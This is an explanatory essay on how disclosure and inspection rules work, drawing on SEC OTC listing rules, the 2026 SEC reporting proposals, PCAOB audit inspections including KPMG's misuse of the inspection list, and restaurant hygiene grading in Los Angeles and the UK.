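The 1964 law applied to companies above a certain size. The Eligibility Rule of January 1999 was much easier to avoid because it applied only to companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a service that displayed price quotations for small companies. Many of these companies did not file reports with the SEC. The rule followed a surge of fraud in OTC shares in the late 1990s and required every company on the board to file.

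NASD, the dealers' association that ran the board, phased in the rule alphabetically. Most companies in the first batch to be removed had ticker symbols from A to AD, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASD to Begin Delisting Certain Bulletin Board Stocks*. One finance chief complained that similar companies further down the alphabet could carry on as before.

Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business publication, reported figures from an early version of a study by Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz. The rule's phase-in schedule covered 5,613 companies. By June 2001 only 34% were still on the OTC Bulletin Board, and NASD had removed almost 59% for failing to comply. Among companies that had not previously filed with the SEC, 74% left rather than start filing. Most moved to the Pink Sheets, a rival service that did not require SEC filings, which roughly doubled to more than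 6,000 securities.

Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, studied a rule that required companies to file with the SEC to stay on the OTC Bulletin Board. They found that the shares of newly compliant companies became easier to trade. The shares of companies that had already been filing also became easier to trade and rose in price, although the rule required nothing new from them. Perhaps investors had been suspicious of every company on the board and became less so once the companies that did not file had gone. The rule mainly harmed smaller companies, which it forced off the board.

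The rule was aimed mainly at companies that did not file, and about three quarters of them left the Bulletin Board to trade elsewhere and still did not file. A regulator who looked only at the Bulletin Board in 2001 would have thought the rule a great success, because selection had again left only companies that filed.

Their shareholders probably lost out. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Twilight Zone* (2013) reports that shares were harder to trade, and their prices less efficient, on the Pink Sheets than on the Bulletin Board. Both measures were worse still on the Grey Market, which had the least information of the three. Some of this may reflect the kinds of companies that end up in each place. The largest could not escape by moving, because, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) explains, companies with more than $10 million in assets and 500 recorded shareholders had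 to file wherever they traded. (The JOBS Act later changed that threshold.)

In 2020, the SEC barred dealers from publicly quoting over-the-counter companies that did not publish current information. In *When Disclosure Pays*, Bartlett and Honigsberg studied more than 3,000 securities whose issuers were not publishing it. Roughly 800 companies began publishing before the September 2021 deadline, and the rest lost their public quotes. The share of the non-disclosing securities with both a buying and a selling price fell from about 90% to under 15%.

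When companies first signaled that they would comply, their shares beat the market by 19.5% over three days. Even companies with no revenue or growing losses gained, so investors seem to have rewarded the commitment to disclose as well as any good news. But the companies that chose not to comply might have gained less if they had complied. Bartlett and Honigsberg also point out that insiders make this choice, which may not suit the other shareholders.

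Some companies left public markets after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened reporting rules and set up inspections of auditors. *Will More Sunlight Fade the Pink Sheets?* (2006) cites a count of 114 companies that filed going-private documents in 2004. Of these, 44 gave high compliance costs as a reason and estimated how much they would save or spend.

The less a firm must give up to avoid a safety rule, the more exit weakens the rule. A company could leave the Bulletin Board and still sell software. Similarly, if the law required audit reports only from members of the national tourist board, Brackfell could resign its membership and keep its cabins running. It could not avoid a law covering every cableway that carries passengers unless it closed.

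### The SEC's proposals in 2026

The SEC now wants to reduce what companies must report. Its chair, Paul Atkins, hopes to reverse a fall in the number of exchange-listed companies from roughly 7,800 in 1997 to 4,700, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). The main changes to reporting were still proposals in late November 2026, and the law firm expects some final rules in early 2027.

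In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report in place of the three quarterly ones that have been compulsory since 1970. An independent auditor would review the half-yearly figures but would not have to audit them (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*). *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) predicts that many companies that switch will keep releasing quarterly figures, at least at first, partly to keep investors interested. If the SEC adopts the rule, researchers will be able to see which companies do so and whether investors treat the others' silence as bad news. A group of Wharton professors think the SEC overstates the change's benefits and understates its harms (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms,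 Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026).

Under a separate proposal more relevant to auditing, the SEC would let companies with a market value below $2 billion publish less. The current limit is $700 million. The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would fall below the new limit. They would no longer need an auditor to attest to their internal controls over financial reporting, the checks meant to catch errors and fraud before they reach the accounts.

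The SEC also proposed in November to cut back disclosure of executive pay, information OTC companies rarely volunteered before 1964. Companies would generally report on two executives instead of five or more, and the SEC estimates the saving at $244,000 per company per year (Akin, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure*, 2026).

Other changes affect what shareholders can do with the information they get. In November 2025, SEC staff said they would stop reviewing companies' decisions to exclude shareholder proposals from the ballot. In September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish the federal right to have such proposals included. Shareholders alarmed by a company's report could still sell their shares, but might find it harder to put the matter to a vote.

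### What share prices reveal about safety

The share-price studies are good evidence that investors value compulsory disclosure and that some companies withhold information their own shareholders would pay for. They are much weaker evidence on whether disclosure makes anything safer. A share price reflects the money investors expect to receive, so an injury affects it only if the company will bear some of the cost, perhaps through compensation, fines or lost customers.

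A firm's share price can even fall because disclosure has worked. In the earlier example of harm to bystanders, a worthwhile repair cost the firm more than buyers would pay for it. If a published audit leads the neighbors to complain until the firm makes the repair, its profits and share price fall. In a study of share prices, that fall would count as evidence against disclosure.

Share prices also respond only to new information. If investors already expect a law to pass, or have guessed that a factory is dangerous, publication may barely move the price even if it prompts managers to fix the factory.

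Leuz and Wysocki (2016), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, found that evidence on the causal effects of disclosure rules was still relatively rare, and that evidence on their real effects, such as changes in what companies do, was lacking. The real effects are what matter for safety. Measuring them requires counting injuries, illnesses or violations, as researchers have done for mining companies that must list safety violations in their financial filings.

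## US inspections of audit firms, partly published and partly withheld

The reliability of compulsory company accounts depends on the accountants who check them. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) reports that in December 2001 the audit firm Deloitte & Touche gave a clean review to its rival Arthur Andersen, which soon afterwards admitted shredding documents about its client Enron. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

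The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its board and must approve its budget and rules. It inspects audit firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year, and those with fewer at least every three years. The law requires it to publish part of its report on each inspection, including any faults it found in particular audits. Faults in a firm's quality control, meaning the training, supervision and checks meant to keep its audits sound, stay secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months.

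### One inspection from start to finish

In 2025 the PCAOB inspected KPMG, one of the "Big Four" audit firms along with Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY) and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), inspectors reviewed 64 audits, mostly of accounts for 2024. They chose 48 because of the risks involved and 12 at random. A specialist team chose the other four to look at current topics, such as audit work that KPMG sent to offshore service centers. Inspectors examined only part of each audit, usually the hardest part.

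George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, describes what happens next in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to dispute its findings with the board, which can change them. Once the board approves a final version, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review any finding before it becomes public. The SEC can decline, but if it accepts, it is supposed to uphold the finding unless the PCAOB acted arbitrarily. In the meantime, the PCAOB normally publishes the rest of the report. Both kinds of challenge are confidential, so outsiders don't learn whether a firm objected.

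Part I of the published report covers particular audits. Its most serious category, Part I.A, lists audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion. Eight of KPMG's 64 audits were in this category. One client, "Issuer B", held customers' assets that it could reach only with passwords stored on mobile devices. KPMG had identified a risk of fraud but did not identify or test any safeguard against the loss or misuse of the devices. At "Issuer H", KPMG did not test any controls over whether certain inventory existed.

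The PCAOB identifies these companies only by a letter and an industry, so an investor in Issuer B has no way of knowing that the report refers to that company. The PCAOB also warns that a Part I.A finding does not necessarily mean that a company's accounts are wrong. Inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to the company's books.

Part I also covers lesser breaches and possible conflicts of interest. In one audit, KPMG's published opinion described procedures the firm had not performed. KPMG told the inspectors about 19 possible breaches of the independence rules over 12 months, seven of which concerned investments in companies it audited.

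Part II covers quality control. The public version replaces it with a page explaining why it is missing, so readers cannot tell whether the inspectors criticized the firm's quality control. The PCAOB also tells readers not to infer such criticisms from the faults in Part I.

The board prints a firm's written response at the end of the firm's inspection report, but the firm can request confidential treatment. The board routinely grants this for comments on points it has corrected or removed from the draft. The published report may therefore include a firm's unsuccessful arguments but omit any that persuaded the board to remove a finding, along with the finding itself.

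### The bargain behind the remediation period

KPMG's report is dated May 21, 2026, so the firm has until May 2027 to deal with any criticisms in Part II. PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) explains the process. Large firms are expected to share a plan with the inspectors within 60 days. At the end of the year, the staff consider whether the firm has made a real change, whether that change addresses the criticism and is well designed, how far the firm has carried it out, and whether it works. The staff then make a recommendation to the board, which decides. A firm that fails has 30 days to ask the SEC to review the decision. Unless the SEC overturns it, the PCAOB publishes the criticism and adds the firm to a public list on its *Remediation* page.

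During the remediation period, an audit firm can keep a fault from being published by fixing it. Suppose publication would cost the firm $10 million in lost business and the fix would cost $6 million. If the PCAOB published the fault immediately, the firm would lose the $10 million regardless, and would have a commercial reason to fix the fault only if doing so won back at least $6 million of business. With the remediation period, the firm can spend $6 million to avoid losing $10 million.

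This works only if publication would hurt the firm. If clients don't care about quality-control criticisms, the firm can save its $6 million and let the PCAOB publish. The PCAOB must also be willing to reject inadequate repairs, and its standard allows leniency. A firm can pass by making "reasonable progress", and the staff may accept a longer plan if the work could not have been finished within a year. A firm that makes strong efforts can pass even when later inspections find the same kind of fault again, so a criticism can stay secret although the problem remains. The staff are stricter about faults that persist for several years, for which more training and internal memos may not be enough.

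Clients and investors also have to wait. If inspectors criticized KPMG's quality control based on its 2024 audits, the public could not learn of it until after May 2027, and then only if KPMG had failed to fix the problems. Investors can perhaps tolerate this, because a weakness in an auditor's training program may never lead to false accounts. Under the same rule at Brackfell, passengers would ride for a year behind latches that only the operator and the regulator knew were faulty. A safety regulator that offered a remediation period would need the power to stop the machine in the meantime.

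### Do clients react?

The PCAOB carried out its threat against a Big Four firm in 2011, when it published criticisms of Deloitte's quality control. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explains that publication means a firm did not make enough progress in the 12 months after the original report. It adds that publication does not show that the firm's quality control is worse than its rivals', or what the firm has done since those 12 months. A company deciding in 2011 whether to keep Deloitte as its auditor therefore could not tell from the criticisms whether Deloitte had since fixed the problems.

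Lennox and Pittman tested whether clients respond to the public part of the report. They examined 545 PCAOB reports published from 2005 to 2007 and counted the clients each audit firm gained and lost over the following year. Of the firms with no reported weaknesses, 21% gained clients overall and 11% lost them. Of those with several weaknesses, 32% gained and 34% lost. Large firms have more clients to win or lose, and they are more likely to have several reported weaknesses because inspectors look at more of their audits. After adjusting for size and other factors, Lennox and Pittman found no significant relationship between reported weaknesses and changes in market share.

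For nearly 25 years before the PCAOB, audit firms reviewed each other under a program run by their professional body. These peer reviews gave each firm an overall rating and disclosed weaknesses in its quality control. An earlier study by Gilles Hilary and Lennox found that firms gained clients after good reviews and lost them after bad ones. Lennox and Pittman attributed this effect mainly to the rating and the quality-control weaknesses. PCAOB reports have no overall rating, and the law usually keeps the quality-control weaknesses secret. When independent PCAOB inspections replaced peer review, clients may therefore have lost the information they found most useful.

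The old peer review system was not very rigorous, though. Audit firms chose their own reviewers, and only 64 of the 1,982 peer reviews in the study ended in anything worse than a clean opinion. Of 26 firms that received a bad opinion and later had another review, 18 switched reviewers, compared with about a third of firms with clean opinions. Once PCAOB inspections began, the firms with the worst peer reviews were the most likely to leave the program.

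Clients' reactions are also an imperfect measure of a report's accuracy. Lennox and Pittman cite a study by Katherine Gunny and Tracey Zhang, which found that accounting violations disclosed by PCAOB inspectors were associated with lower-quality earnings figures at the audit firms' clients, while peer reviews had no significant relationship to earnings quality. And only 10 of the 545 PCAOB reports concerned the Big Four, so the results mostly describe small audit firms.

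Studies disagree about the effects of releasing Part II. *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, by McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, cites a 2014 study by Albert Nagy among the evidence that these releases damage audit firms' reputations and drive away clients. If so, firms have some reason to avoid publication. But *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, by Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), found no reaction to the release after controlling for changes in market share during the previous year.

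Buslepp and colleagues found that the losses came earlier. Firms that the PCAOB had criticized for how they performed audits lost market share after Part I came out. Firms criticized for how they were managed lost it after the remediation period ended but before Part II became public. The researchers conclude that clients seem to know the contents of Part II before it is published. Clients may have asked their audit firms, since the PCAOB allows the firms to discuss unpublished findings with a client's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts.

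The arrangement may still work despite this, because a firm has a reason to fix problems properly if it expects its clients to find out when it doesn't. But ordinary investors are left out. They cannot question the auditor and may be the last to learn what it did wrong.

Neither of the market-share studies can show whether the remediation period improves quality control. Outsiders can read only the criticisms that firms failed to fix, so they cannot compare these with the ones that firms fixed, or check whether the PCAOB was right to accept the fixes.

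### How KPMG got the inspection list

An audit firm can also improve its published results by finding out which audits the inspectors will read. McKenna and colleagues used trial transcripts to study how KPMG did this.

In 2014 inspectors found serious deficiencies in 54% of the KPMG audits they reviewed. That December the PCAOB told KPMG's leaders that it was worried about the results, the firm's slow response to criticism, and the example its senior people set. KPMG expanded the national office responsible for audit quality and began monitoring its audits of banks' loan losses more closely. It also hired people from the PCAOB, rewarded teams for clean inspections, and paid a data analytics company to predict which audits the inspectors would choose.

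From 2015 to 2017, KPMG also obtained the names of audits on the PCAOB's confidential inspection list, so its teams could alter their working papers before the inspectors arrived. A whistleblower reported this to KPMG's leadership in February 2017, and two months later the firm announced the departure of six people, including the head of its US audit practice. In January 2018, federal prosecutors charged those involved with conspiracy and wire fraud. Several former partners were convicted.

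The trial revealed the names of some companies whose audits the PCAOB had inspected, which the PCAOB never publishes. Over the next two years these companies became more likely to leave KPMG, whereas its clients in general did not. KPMG's fees for non-audit work at the named companies also fell, possibly because it was offering them discounts to stay. At the named banks in KPMG's loan-loss monitoring program, the quality of loan-loss figures declined after the scandal.

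These findings give some support to the rule that keeps clients anonymous, since the named companies may have suffered for their auditor's misconduct. They also show why an inspector needs to keep its plans secret even if it publishes its results. KPMG's teams could use the list to improve the files that inspectors would open, without benefiting other clients, and the published results would then not reflect the firm's ordinary work.

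### The sudden improvement in 2025

On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest audit firms. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports how many of each firm's audits had Part I.A deficiencies, the most serious kind.

| Firm | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
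| EY | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| **Big Four together** | **50 of 255 (20%)** | **20 of 256 (8%)** |
| BDO | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The Big Four's combined rate had been 26% in 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Either the firms got much better at auditing or the PCAOB got easier to satisfy, and the public record doesn't show which.

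There are good reasons to believe that audits improved. The rate was already falling, and George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said during the 2025 inspections that he expected it to fall again, as reported in Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. He said this before the current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. EY credits its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the industry's Center for Audit Quality also attributes the lower rates to progress in fixing earlier problems, though neither it nor EY is neutral.

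Kramer is skeptical. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been about 17%, or 14% based on the trend since 2023. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. One large law firm was telling audit firms there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings.

The dates on the reports are also odd. A year earlier, all of the Big Four's reports had the same date. This time, KPMG's and Deloitte's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Kramer thinks PwC or EY more likely challenged some of the findings than that the PCAOB's new board members needed time to settle in, since they were ready to approve two of the reports in May. He suspects the PCAOB more than the SEC of removing the findings, because the board normally publishes a redacted report during an SEC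 review, and none appeared.

EY had both the latest report and the largest improvement. Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Kramer does not claim that any of them intervened, but he wants the PCAOB and the SEC to confirm that the three stayed out of any challenge by EY. He also admits that his explanation is speculation based on further speculation.

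Other evidence weakly suggests that the regulator became more lenient. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and its penalties fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). But discipline is separate from inspection, and an agency could ease up on one without the other. Audit regulators worldwide reported slightly more findings in 2025 than in 2024 (Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*). That makes a large worldwide improvement in the big firms' methods less likely, but the American firms could still have improved on their own.

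Kramer puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB does not choose most audits at random, which makes this calculation less informative. If inspectors picked easier audits in 2025, or looked at easier parts of them, the deficiency rate could fall without better auditing or any interference with the findings. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable between years.

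In KPMG's report, among the audits that inspectors chose for reasons other than risk, 4 of 15 had serious deficiencies in 2023, 1 of 16 in 2024 and none of 16 in 2025. This decline could not come from a change in how inspectors choose risky audits, but they could have become less strict in judging audits, and the samples are very small.

Some real improvement seems likely, but how much is harder to say. At the rates Kramer would have expected, the Big Four would have had about 36 to 44 seriously deficient audits instead of 20. The dispute is over roughly 16 to 24 audits, or about five per firm. Either a good year or a few successful objections at each firm could account for that difference.

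In March 2025, the PCAOB announced that it had published a staff analysis alongside the previous year's reports. In 2026, the staff report explaining the results didn't come out until October, two months after the results themselves and after Kramer had complained of the board's silence. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the staff found improvement across a broad range of firms. That doesn't settle the matter, since all of those firms have the same regulator.

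Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would help a great deal, but the law keeps the drafts secret. Kramer suggests that audit committees ask their auditors which findings were removed and why. An auditor whose draft matched its final report would have good reason to say so, so a committee could take a refusal as a sign that findings were removed. Investors would still not learn the answer. Congress could demand one in public, and Kramer thinks the confidentiality rules probably would not prevent this, although no court has decided the question. Readers of redacted AI audit reports may face the same difficulty, because they see only what someone else chose to leave in.

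### Plans for inspections, and the metrics that never arrived

In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis argues that a small, unrepresentative selection of audits is a poor basis for judging a whole firm. He wants inspectors to focus on each firm's quality-control system and to use individual audits mainly to check how well that system works. He points to Arthur Andersen, where local offices had become so independent that the firm could not reliably enforce the right accounting answer even when people knew it.

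The law keeps the quality control part of an inspection secret, so under the new approach inspectors could learn more about audit firms while the public learns less. Logothetis says he does not intend to make reports less transparent or to move findings into less visible sections, and he expects the approach to make findings about individual audits clearer. In April 2026 he also said that inspectors might examine more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

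The PCAOB set up an outside advisory group in May 2026 to help with the redesign, and in August it released the staff's discussion materials (PCAOB, 2026). The board has not adopted any of the ideas in them. Inspectors currently review about 64 audits at each of the Big Four. In the staff's illustration, they would conduct 10 to 25 traditional audit reviews at a large firm with lower risks and 25 to 60 at one with higher risks, plus some targeted reviews at both.

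The staff would also replace the current categories with a severity scale, with "audit failure" at the top. Significant findings about individual audits would remain public, but some minor breaches that now appear in Part I would no longer be reported. Quality-control deficiencies would still be secret for at least 12 months. A clearer scale could help investors, but it would also end the series of comparable Part I.A rates. If the PCAOB adopts it soon, nobody will be able to use later years' rates to check whether the 8% rate lasted.

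According to Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, the SEC approved amendments on November 2, 2026 to the PCAOB's quality-control standard, which requires audit firms to design quality-control procedures and report on them to the PCAOB every year.

Rules that the PCAOB adopted in November 2024 and later withdrew would have given the public information that did not depend on inspectors' judgments. Audit firms would have had to disclose more about themselves and publish standard metrics about the firm and its larger audits. Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* explains that investor advocates had long wanted such figures to help shareholders decide whether to approve a company's auditor. Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics* reports that the accountants' professional body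 argued the rules would harm investors and capital markets.

The rules never received the SEC approval they needed. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025) records that the PCAOB withdrew them in February 2025. The PCAOB said it would do more work on them, but the staff's latest sketch of a new inspection report omits a section on audit metrics that was in the first version.

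## Food hygiene grades posted by law or by choice

A diner in Los Angeles can see a restaurant's hygiene grade in its window, while an investor who wants to know how KPMG did in its last inspection has to read a long report about unnamed companies. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for many years before it required them to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to require grade cards, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

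Inspectors start from 100 and deduct a fixed number of points for each fault, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for evidence of cockroaches and 2 for a working but dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earns an A, the 80s earn a B and the 70s a C. The card shows the numerical score if it is below 70.

Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to make posting compulsory. Inspectors issued cards everywhere, so a restaurant in a city without the rule got the same inspection and the same card, but could choose whether to post it. Most cities adopted the rule within a year.

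### What changed when the cards appeared

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) uses data on every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to about 90, but roughly 10 of those 15 points came from two changes to the county's scoring rules. The table shows the paper's estimates of the cards' own effects.

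| Change due to grade cards | Posting compulsory | Posting voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | +4.40 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue of A restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue of B restaurants | +0.7% | Not clearly different from A |
| Revenue of C restaurants | −1% | Not clearly different from A |
| Hospital admissions for foodborne illness | −20% | −13% |

Before grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once posting was compulsory, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The revenue estimates compare inspected restaurants with those not yet inspected under the new system. Inspectors visited at random times, so the two groups should have been much alike.

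Voluntary posting raised scores nearly as much as compulsory posting, and the 1.15-point gap is statistically significant only at the 10% level. This could mean that restaurants will disclose without a law once they have a standard card to put up. But restaurants in the voluntary cities could see that posting would probably become compulsory and may have cleaned up in advance, so Jin and Leslie do not treat the result as strong evidence either way.

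The revenue figures give more reason to doubt that voluntary posting works as well as mandatory posting. Where posting was voluntary, restaurants with a B or C did not clearly do worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led diners to believe that every restaurant had to post its card, so they assumed that one without a card had not yet been inspected. This would have let restaurants with bad results pass for ones with no result, as in the theory of silence.

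### The difference between 89 and 90

Average annual revenue in the sample was about $260,000, so the 5% gap between an A and a B was worth about $13,000 a year to a typical restaurant. A single point in the inspector's score could decide which grade a restaurant received.

Before restaurants had grade cards, the distribution of their hygiene scores was smooth. Afterwards it had a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score for an A, and a much smaller one at 80, whether posting was compulsory or voluntary. Some restaurants may have worked out how to reach 90 and stopped there, since a higher score would not have improved their grade. Jin and Leslie think it much more plausible that inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short of a higher grade.

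As with the PCAOB's 2025 results, higher scores could reflect better work or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie tried to distinguish these explanations by examining building faults, such as poor ventilation or walls that staff cannot clean. An inspector cannot easily ignore these faults, because a colleague may make the next visit and ask why nobody recorded them. Building faults fell by about 19%, which suggests at least some of the improvement was real.

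Grade inflation may also get worse as a grading system ages. In *Fudging the nudge* (2012), Ho found grade inflation in San Diego, which has graded its restaurants since 1947. In New York, he found that scores varied so much between inspectors that the grades were unreliable.

### A salmonella outbreak in the wrong place

The fall in hospital admissions made the Los Angeles cards famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since introduced restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the policy debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Nobody had re-examined the finding for nearly 15 years. Ho and colleagues became interested in it while designing a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and King County. They found that hospital admissions for foodborne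 illness were so erratic that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect in the trial, and they wanted to know why Los Angeles had been different.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illness with other digestive disorders, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. In 1998, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state, while admissions for other digestive disorders in Los Angeles rose by 2.9%. Their hospital data began in 1995, so there are only three earlier years in which to check whether this apparently convincing difference was unusual.

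Ho and colleagues reproduced the original result and extended the hospital records back to 1983. They also collected the reports of foodborne illness that California's doctors and laboratories must file, which cover far more cases than hospital records. The longer series shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history struck Southern California shortly before the study period and peaked in Los Angeles around 1994. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and cases fell for several years.

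Foodborne illness also declined outside Los Angeles. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 17% after 1997 in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California. When Ho and colleagues ran the original model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grade cards, they found an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

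They also found that the original model wrongly assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Foodborne illness was falling there while the other disorders were rising, so the model averaged the two trends and predicted little change in foodborne illness. This made the fall in Los Angeles look exceptional. With Southern California as the comparison, the original model estimates that grading reduced foodborne illness admissions by about 24%, and the corrected model estimates no reduction.

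The correction alone does not eliminate the effect. If the comparison is still the whole of the rest of California, and the list of illnesses is the original one, the corrected model gives a fall of about 18% under compulsory posting. This shrinks to about 10%, which could easily be chance, once the list includes campylobacter, a bacterium that causes about as many confirmed cases as salmonella. (Jin and Leslie had left it out because they counted only illnesses that come from food at least 90% of the time, and for campylobacter the figure is about 80%.)

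Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that their conclusion holds when Los Angeles is compared with central and northern California, though they agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California is insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may also have affected nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019) that adding two more years of earlier data removes any sign of an effect. They also argued that such spillovers would undermine the original study too, since it compared neighboring cities.

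The critics' argument is stronger. The outbreak was regional, so the fairest comparison is with other counties that had it. Spillovers could explain the pattern only if window cards in Los Angeles reduced illness about as much in San Diego, 120 miles away, as in Los Angeles.

The cards may still have prevented some illness. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 of these admissions a year, so one contaminated batch of eggs can hide the effect of cleaner kitchens. Ho and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their critique that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect. They also did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that restaurants and diners respond to the cards still stands.

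The reassessment also weakens the wider case for disclosure. Fung, Graham and Weil used the Los Angeles grade cards as their model of a well-designed disclosure policy, and Bubb asked why grading had reduced illness there more than in other cities. Part of the reason may be that Los Angeles introduced its cards as an outbreak was ending.

### Stickers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland

Since 2010, local inspectors in England, Wales and Northern Ireland have given food businesses a rating from 0 (urgent improvement necessary) to 5 (very good), based on food handling, the premises, and how the business manages food safety. Businesses in England can choose whether to display their rating, but those in Wales have had to display it at the entrance since 2013, and those in Northern Ireland since 2016.

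The Food Standards Agency, which runs the scheme, sent mystery shoppers to 1,336 businesses in autumn 2025. They found a sticker at 95% of those in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England. Covert visits are a much better measure than asking the businesses. In a telephone survey, 86% of English businesses said their sticker was clearly visible to customers.

In Wales and Northern Ireland, display rates hardly varied with the rating. Even among the few businesses rated 0 to 2, 16 of 19 in Wales and 4 of 6 in Northern Ireland had a sticker up. The pattern in England was very different. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the first three.

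| Current rating | English businesses visited | Displayed a sticker | Share of businesses with a sticker | Share of businesses without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 303 | 81% | 81% | 39% |
| 4 | 88 | 51% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 37 | 29% | 4% | 18% |
| 0–2 | 20 | 5% | Under 1% | 13% |

Four in five of the stickers on display in England showed a rating of 5 and very few showed a low one, so customers who relied on them would overestimate how hygienic kitchens were overall. Kitchens with low ratings are somewhat overrepresented in the table because the agency deliberately visited extra ones.

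The Food Standards Agency also sent shoppers to 413 English businesses rated 0 to 2. Only 71 displayed a sticker, and only one of those stickers was correct. Of the 71, 42% displayed a 5 and 37% a 4, mostly from earlier inspections. England has 12,056 businesses with these ratings, according to the agency's technical report on the visits, *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (2026). If the ones visited are typical, about 2,000 English businesses with a poor rating are displaying a better one. A voluntary scheme therefore needs someone to remove old stickers, because a wrong sticker may be worse for customers than no sticker.

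Businesses rated 0 to 2 make up 3% of the English total. Of these, 82% display no sticker, compared with 30% of all English businesses. About 8% of businesses without a sticker therefore have a rating this low (0.03 × 0.82 ÷ 0.30), compared with under 1% of those with one. A missing sticker is a warning sign, but a customer who assumed it meant a low rating would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

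Many businesses with good ratings don't display them for mundane reasons. English businesses that reported having no visible sticker most often said that they had nowhere suitable to put one (26%) or had never received one (18%). Others seem to think only high ratings are worth displaying. In England, 47% of businesses thought only a 5 was good enough, and fewer than 2% would accept a 2 or below.

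Some of the best restaurants may choose not to post their grades. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade posted online. Among restaurants that earned an A, the better ones were less likely to post it than the weaker ones. The researchers think the weaker A restaurants used the grade to stand out, while the better ones signaled confidence by not posting it.

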